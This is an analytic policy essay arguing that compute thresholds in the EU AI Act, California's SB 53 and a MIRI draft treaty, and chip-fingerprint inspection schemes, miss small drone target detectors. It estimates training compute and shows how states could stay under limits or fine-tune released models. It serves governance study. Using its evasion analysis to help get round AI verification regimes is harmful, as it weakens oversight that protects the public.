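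A model small enough to fit on each module avoids that problem, but the connection between modules then limits the speed of training. With 8 gigabytes of memory, the limit is around 500 million parameters. Suppose each module trains on its own share of a text and then sends its corrections to the others. Processing 2,000 words or word fragments takes 6 × 10¹² FLOP, or a little over a second at 30 percent of the module's rated speed. The corrections amount to 1 gigabyte, which takes 13 minutes to send at 10 megabits per second, so the module would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting.

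Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections only once every few hundred steps, which makes it feasible to train the small model over ordinary internet connections. These methods don't remove the memory limit, and they still need modules that stay on and connected for weeks. An attack drone is stored without power for most of its existence, then flies once for perhaps 15 minutes, often through jamming, and explodes. If a million Orin Nanos ran at full rated speed throughout their only flights, they would do 1.5 × 10²² operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-3.

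An army could instead take the million modules out of their crates and wire them together into a data centre, but it would be a poor one for the money. At 25 watts each, the modules would draw 25 megawatts, slightly more power than 16,500 H100s use with their servers and cooling, and they would have much slower connections and far less memory per chip.

However, a single module is enough to train another drone's detector. One Orin Nano running at 30 percent of its 16-bit rating could retrain the small network on 20,000 pictures in less than three hours. At 5 percent, which may be closer to what a small network achieves, it would take 17 hours.

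## Why compute thresholds do not cover these drones

One graphics card can train a small drone detector from scratch in 21 hours, while companies train the most advanced general-purpose models on thousands of specialised chips for months. Proposals to verify AI agreements by measuring compute rely on training runs being that large, because a government can hide a file far more easily than a building full of chips.

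### How inspectors would check a large training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design for checking how AI models are trained, and later proposals build on it. So few factories make advanced data-centre chips that governments could record every chip and its owner. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data and settings. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and test whether the training described in the developer's record could have produced them.

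A large training run leaves evidence on thousands of chips, and inspectors need to find only one of those chips to detect it. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, assuming 10 million chips in use. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

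Shavit's scheme would almost never catch a drone developer. An H100 working at 40 percent of its rated speed needs about an hour for the small detector's 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With one fingerprint every ten days, only about 1 in 230 such runs would leave one. The developer could also use a gaming card, which the scheme does not cover. Shavit gives "computer vision models for autonomous terrorism drones" as an example of harmful training that the scheme can't cover.

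*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, each meant to work even if the others fail. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Governments could start on these last three soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The technical methods still need a lot of research, and a determined state could probably get around them today.

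Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed for two months do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 3 million times as much as the small detector needs. Their list of rules that states might want to verify includes limits on military models, but they caution that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. Recognising tanks from a drone is a very narrow use.

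### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
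| Draft treaty by MIRI researchers, 2025 | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Same draft | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibition |
| Same draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |

The EU threshold comes from the European Commission's official text, *Article 51*. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category if it is equally capable, but only if it is a general-purpose model. A network that only recognises vehicles isn't one, however much computing went into it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, describes a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, which a vehicle-recognition network can't do.

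The EU AI Act doesn't cover military drones anyway. It excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Negotiators settled this exclusion in the final stages of the talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The use must be exclusive, so a civilian detector isn't exempt just because an army also uses it. The computing threshold still wouldn't apply to the detector, since it isn't general-purpose.

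California's law has a similar restriction. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers only models that are designed for general output, suit a wide range of tasks, and use more than 10²⁶ operations in training, including later fine-tuning. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

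The American order also covered computing clusters, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2023), or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* gives the lower threshold for biological models. A later order, 14409, directs agencies to work on cyber security and on how advanced models might be used in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

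*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest proposal with detailed numbers. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably lead to human extinction. The treaty would require governments to declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no approval or oversight. Scher and colleagues say their broad definition of AI needs refining so that it doesn't cover "obviously-safe" software such as image recognition.

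### The gap in powers of ten

The next table shows how far four training runs fall below each threshold. A gap of 6 means the threshold is a million times the compute used in the run.

| Threshold | Retraining a small detector (5 × 10¹⁶) | Small detector from scratch (1.5 × 10¹⁸) | Largest YOLOv8 (4.6 × 10¹⁹) | Extreme case (7.7 × 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (SB 53, US order) | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
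| 10²⁵ (EU) | 8.3 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI, prohibition) | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 10²³ (MIRI, further training) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 10²² (MIRI, approval) | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The computing estimates for drone software could be wrong by a factor of 31. Even with an error that large, all of the realistic runs, including the large detector, would stay below the strictest threshold.

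The extreme case, which combines the largest network, large images and 5 million training pictures, comes much closer, at 77 percent of the amount of compute that would need approval. A small error in the estimate could put it above that threshold. But a developer who wanted to avoid the inspectors could make 100 passes through the pictures instead of 500. Eight H100s, half the number allowed in an undeclared cluster, could finish even the full run in four weeks.

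Even combined, many training runs would stay below the thresholds. Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone. Retraining a small detector for each one every week for a year would take about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the lowest threshold in the table.

### Who a lower threshold would catch

A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP would cover training the small detector from scratch but not retraining, which is what most developers need to do. Covering retraining too would mean lowering the limit to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single graphics card reaches in eight minutes. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of these cards a year, mostly to gamers.

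A compute limit low enough to cover these drones would also cover students doing course projects, biologists who train cameras to count deer, firms that make weed-spotting tractors and factories that check bottles for cracks. Hospitals and carmakers would far exceed it. Almost none of the reports would concern weapons, and an army could still secretly train its detector on a laptop.

Inspectors would have trouble finding even computing clusters much larger than a laptop. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. Shavit objects on principle to enforcing rules on small-scale training, because that would mean policing people's personal computers.

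Governments may have to lower the thresholds over time for reasons unrelated to drones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Under Anthony Aguirre's proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency could lower the limit to compensate. If the agency cut the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP to a third of its level each year, the threshold would cover the small detector after about eight years, but by then it would also apply to anyone with a good gaming computer.

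A treaty could set a separate threshold of 10¹⁶ FLOP for networks trained to recognise tanks or soldiers, but no army at war would allow the inspections needed to enforce it. Inspectors would have to search the files on an army's ordinary computers to see what its networks had been trained to recognise. The threshold would leave most civilian developers unaffected, and civilian companies would mostly obey it, but the treaty would be aimed at armies. The American order set a similar special threshold for biology models, a thousand times lower than the one for other models.

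### What a register of small chips would show

The MIRI draft treaty probably comes closer to covering the drones' own chips than was intended. Its definition of AI chips includes neural processing units, the type of circuit in the Skynode S and most new phones, though a later annex would set the exact boundary. For chips outside large clusters, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and the commentary mentions sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An Orin NX has about a twenty-fifth of an H100's computing power.

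The definition of a cluster covers chips stored in the same place and counts their memory as well as their speed. The limit of 16 H100s corresponds to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a depot with 161 drones, each carrying an 8-gigabyte Orin Nano, would exceed it. If only speed counted, it would take about 960 drones. On a literal reading, the army would have to declare the depot as if it were a data centre and give 14 days' notice before moving any drones.

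Negotiators would surely remove this accident, but it shows that an agreement based on counting chips could include drones. Such an agreement would have to be far more intrusive than anything now proposed. It would take almost 14,000 of the slower Skynode S boards in one place to reach the limit on computing speed, and an army that spreads its drones among brigades would rarely have that many together.

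A register could also record that an army had bought 20,000 Jetsons, but not whether they were in reconnaissance drones, in attack drones that follow a target the pilot has marked, or in drones that choose their own targets. An inspector would have to read a module's software to find out, and the owner could replace that software the next day. Most of the registered modules would soon be destroyed, and the other side would have to accept the owner's word that a drone had exploded at the front and that nobody had moved its computer elsewhere.

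Licensing small modules may raise the price of a drone, but like registration, it doesn't show what the drone does. Licences also face the same smuggling problem as export controls.

### Looking inside data centres

Inspecting a data centre makes sense when the forbidden activity uses much of its computing. A centre with 1,000 H100s provides 24,000 chip-hours a day, and training a small detector takes about one. Even if inspectors could account for all but 1 percent of the computing, which would be very good, the remaining 240 chip-hours would be enough to train more than 200 detectors a day.

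Inspectors could learn more by reading the code, but the MIRI draft treaty gives them no reason to object to the training of drone models. It requires monitoring of the chips in a declared cluster but allows training below 10²² FLOP without approval. The owner could also move the work to a single computer outside the cluster.

Whistleblowers and interviews would reveal less about these drones than about a large project such as a frontier model, which needs many engineers, any of whom might talk. A handful of people can build a drone's detection model, and they may believe they are defending their country and have no wish to report the work.

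Ukraine's servers for analysing drone video may need anything from a few data-centre chips to a few hundred. At the upper end they would exceed the cluster limit, and Ukraine would have to declare them and accept monitoring. It could probably keep running its existing recognition software, since the draft is meant to preserve the use of current AI. Inspectors would then be monitoring the analysts' servers but not the attack drones.

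### Models that are already public

Most drone developers start from a detector that someone else has trained. It is too late for governments to restrict the current detectors, because people all over the world have copies, and the smallest take up only a few megabytes, about as much as a photograph. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can stop the use of models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) have been released. They propose instead to ban modifications that use more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Retraining a detector on 20,000 pictures takes about one two-millionth of that.

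Stopping future releases of pretrained detectors would have only a small effect, because the old ones still work. Russia's V2U runs one from 2020. Even if every pretrained detector disappeared, a developer with a public photograph collection and one graphics card could train a small replacement in less than a day.

Restrictions on much larger models could make it harder to label pictures automatically, but the developer could pay people to label them. Combat footage is harder to replace, and governments already control much of it, as Ukraine does through Avengers. Because these governments want the drones themselves, their control can keep the footage from an enemy but gives a treaty partner no assurance.

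### Would larger onboard models close the gap?

A future drone might carry a general model that processes both images and text. It could check a detector's output against other details in the scene, for example by detecting a red cross on a truck's roof. The V2U's YOLOv5 can't do that unless someone trains it to.

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an Orin Nano. Processing one picture as 1,000 small units takes 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.6 seconds on an Orin NX running at 30 percent of its rated speed. A drone at 90 km/h flies 15 m in that time, so the model is too slow for steering but fast enough to check a target now and then while a simple tracker follows it.

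Training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit, three times as many as running the model. With 2 trillion units of training data, the total is

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

which is eight times the MIRI draft's approval threshold. Under that draft, a state that wanted to train such a model itself would have to show inspectors its code and data and get permission from both the United States and China. So larger onboard models could bring some military training under the strictest proposal. The European threshold would still be about 120 times higher, and the Californian one 1,200 times.

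A state can easily avoid even the strict draft of the treaty by adapting a model that someone has already released. Training the 7-billion-parameter model further with three passes through 20,000 pictures takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/40,000 of the limit on further training. Only the model's original developer would have done a training run big enough to need approval, possibly years before the treaty existed.

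The gap could open again for new models too. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a model as capable as this one would need less than 10²² FLOP after about two years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training methods partly to stop that trend. However, their draft lets officials approve exceptions for self-driving vehicles, even above the prohibition threshold. A network trained to recognise trucks and pedestrians for a self-driving car has learned much of what an attack drone needs to target them.

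### Obeying every limit and still gaining an edge

People worried about the most advanced general-purpose models don't see this gap as a defect. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make. Scher and colleagues want to prevent an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and banning tank detectors would do nothing to prevent that. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in leaving small-scale computing alone, because doing so limits government overreach. Earlier arms treaties also had gaps. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect.

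A defence ministry may be concerned that the MIRI draft treaty does not limit these drones. Suppose that two rivals sign it and both obey it. One of them then spends five years collecting footage, retraining small detectors and building a million drones that find vehicles by themselves. It never trains anything above 10²² FLOP, so it does not need the inspectors' approval. Its rival has no grounds for complaint under the treaty and learns very little from it about the drones. If they go to war, the first country could have a large advantage.

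Both views are right about the facts, but the second is an objection to a treaty presented as a limit on military AI, not to one aimed at dangerous general models. The narrower treaty might even be easier to sign because it leaves the drones out. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse limits that could put them at a strategic disadvantage, and an army gives up less if it can keep improving its drones. A country losing the drone race could still resist, hoping that a larger model would help it write better software or plan its attacks. For now that hope is a weak reason to refuse, because the drones in Ukraine depend mostly on small models, combat footage and factories.

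### The UN talks

International law still covers the military AI that the EU act excludes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, which reproduces the official explanation of the exclusion, calls public international law the more appropriate framework. The laws of war apply to every drone strike, but they contain no specific rule on weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have been trying to agree on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries.

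Rules of this kind govern what a weapon does and how soldiers use it. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever components they contain. A rule on drones could similarly forbid them to select people as targets, restrict them to areas without civilians, or require an operator to approve each strike. It would apply equally to a drone with a $50 module and one with a $600 Jetson.

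The convention's review conference in November 2026 produced little. It began with a Russian dispute over observers' rights that disrupted the proceedings (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

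The conference agreed only to continue talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the result leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so a few countries can block what 98 countries want.

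Those 98 could negotiate their own treaty, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined that ban. Ukraine did, but moved to leave it in 2025, arguing that it couldn't remain bound by a rule Russia hadn't accepted. A drone treaty without Russia would put Ukraine in the same position. Even if both countries joined, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, since a software update can turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't.
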